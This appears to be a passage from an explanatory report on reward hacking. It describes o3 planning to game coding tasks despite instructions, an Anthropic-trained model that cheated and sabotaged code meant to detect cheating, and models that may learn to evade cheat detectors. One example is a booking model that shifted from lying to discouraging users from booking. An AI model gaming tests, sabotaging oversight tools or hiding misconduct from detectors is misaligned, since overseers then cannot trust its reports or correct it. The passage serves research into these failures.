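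METR had less success when it added different instructions to a programming task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to game the task in most runs. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 planned to game the task in 14 of 20 runs. Clear instructions can help a lot, but how much depends on the model and the task.

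In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then knowingly trained it in exploitable environments that Anthropic had used in real training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

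One of the researchers' remedies, which they call *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour beyond cheating fell by 75–90%. They suggest that a model which cheats against instructions learns to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, and that permission breaks this association.

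The method doesn't bring the proxy closer to the target, since the tests still reward code that doesn't work and the model still writes it. But it limits what else the model learns from the faulty tests, which is valuable if designers can't find every fault. The researchers also told the model how to cheat before the experiment began, so the results show what can happen in real training environments but not how often.

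Developers could instead detect cheating during training and penalise it, but METR warned in 2025 that this might teach models to cheat in ways the detector misses. The booking model did this when it stopped lying and began to discourage users from booking. METR thought it safer to use the detector to find faults in the scoring program and then fix them, so that no model can exploit them.

OpenAI penalised cheating when it trained Astra, and Astra left the planted flags alone. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or its remaining misconduct may be harder to see. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, and that checking whether such a model had merely learned to avoid detection would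 require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
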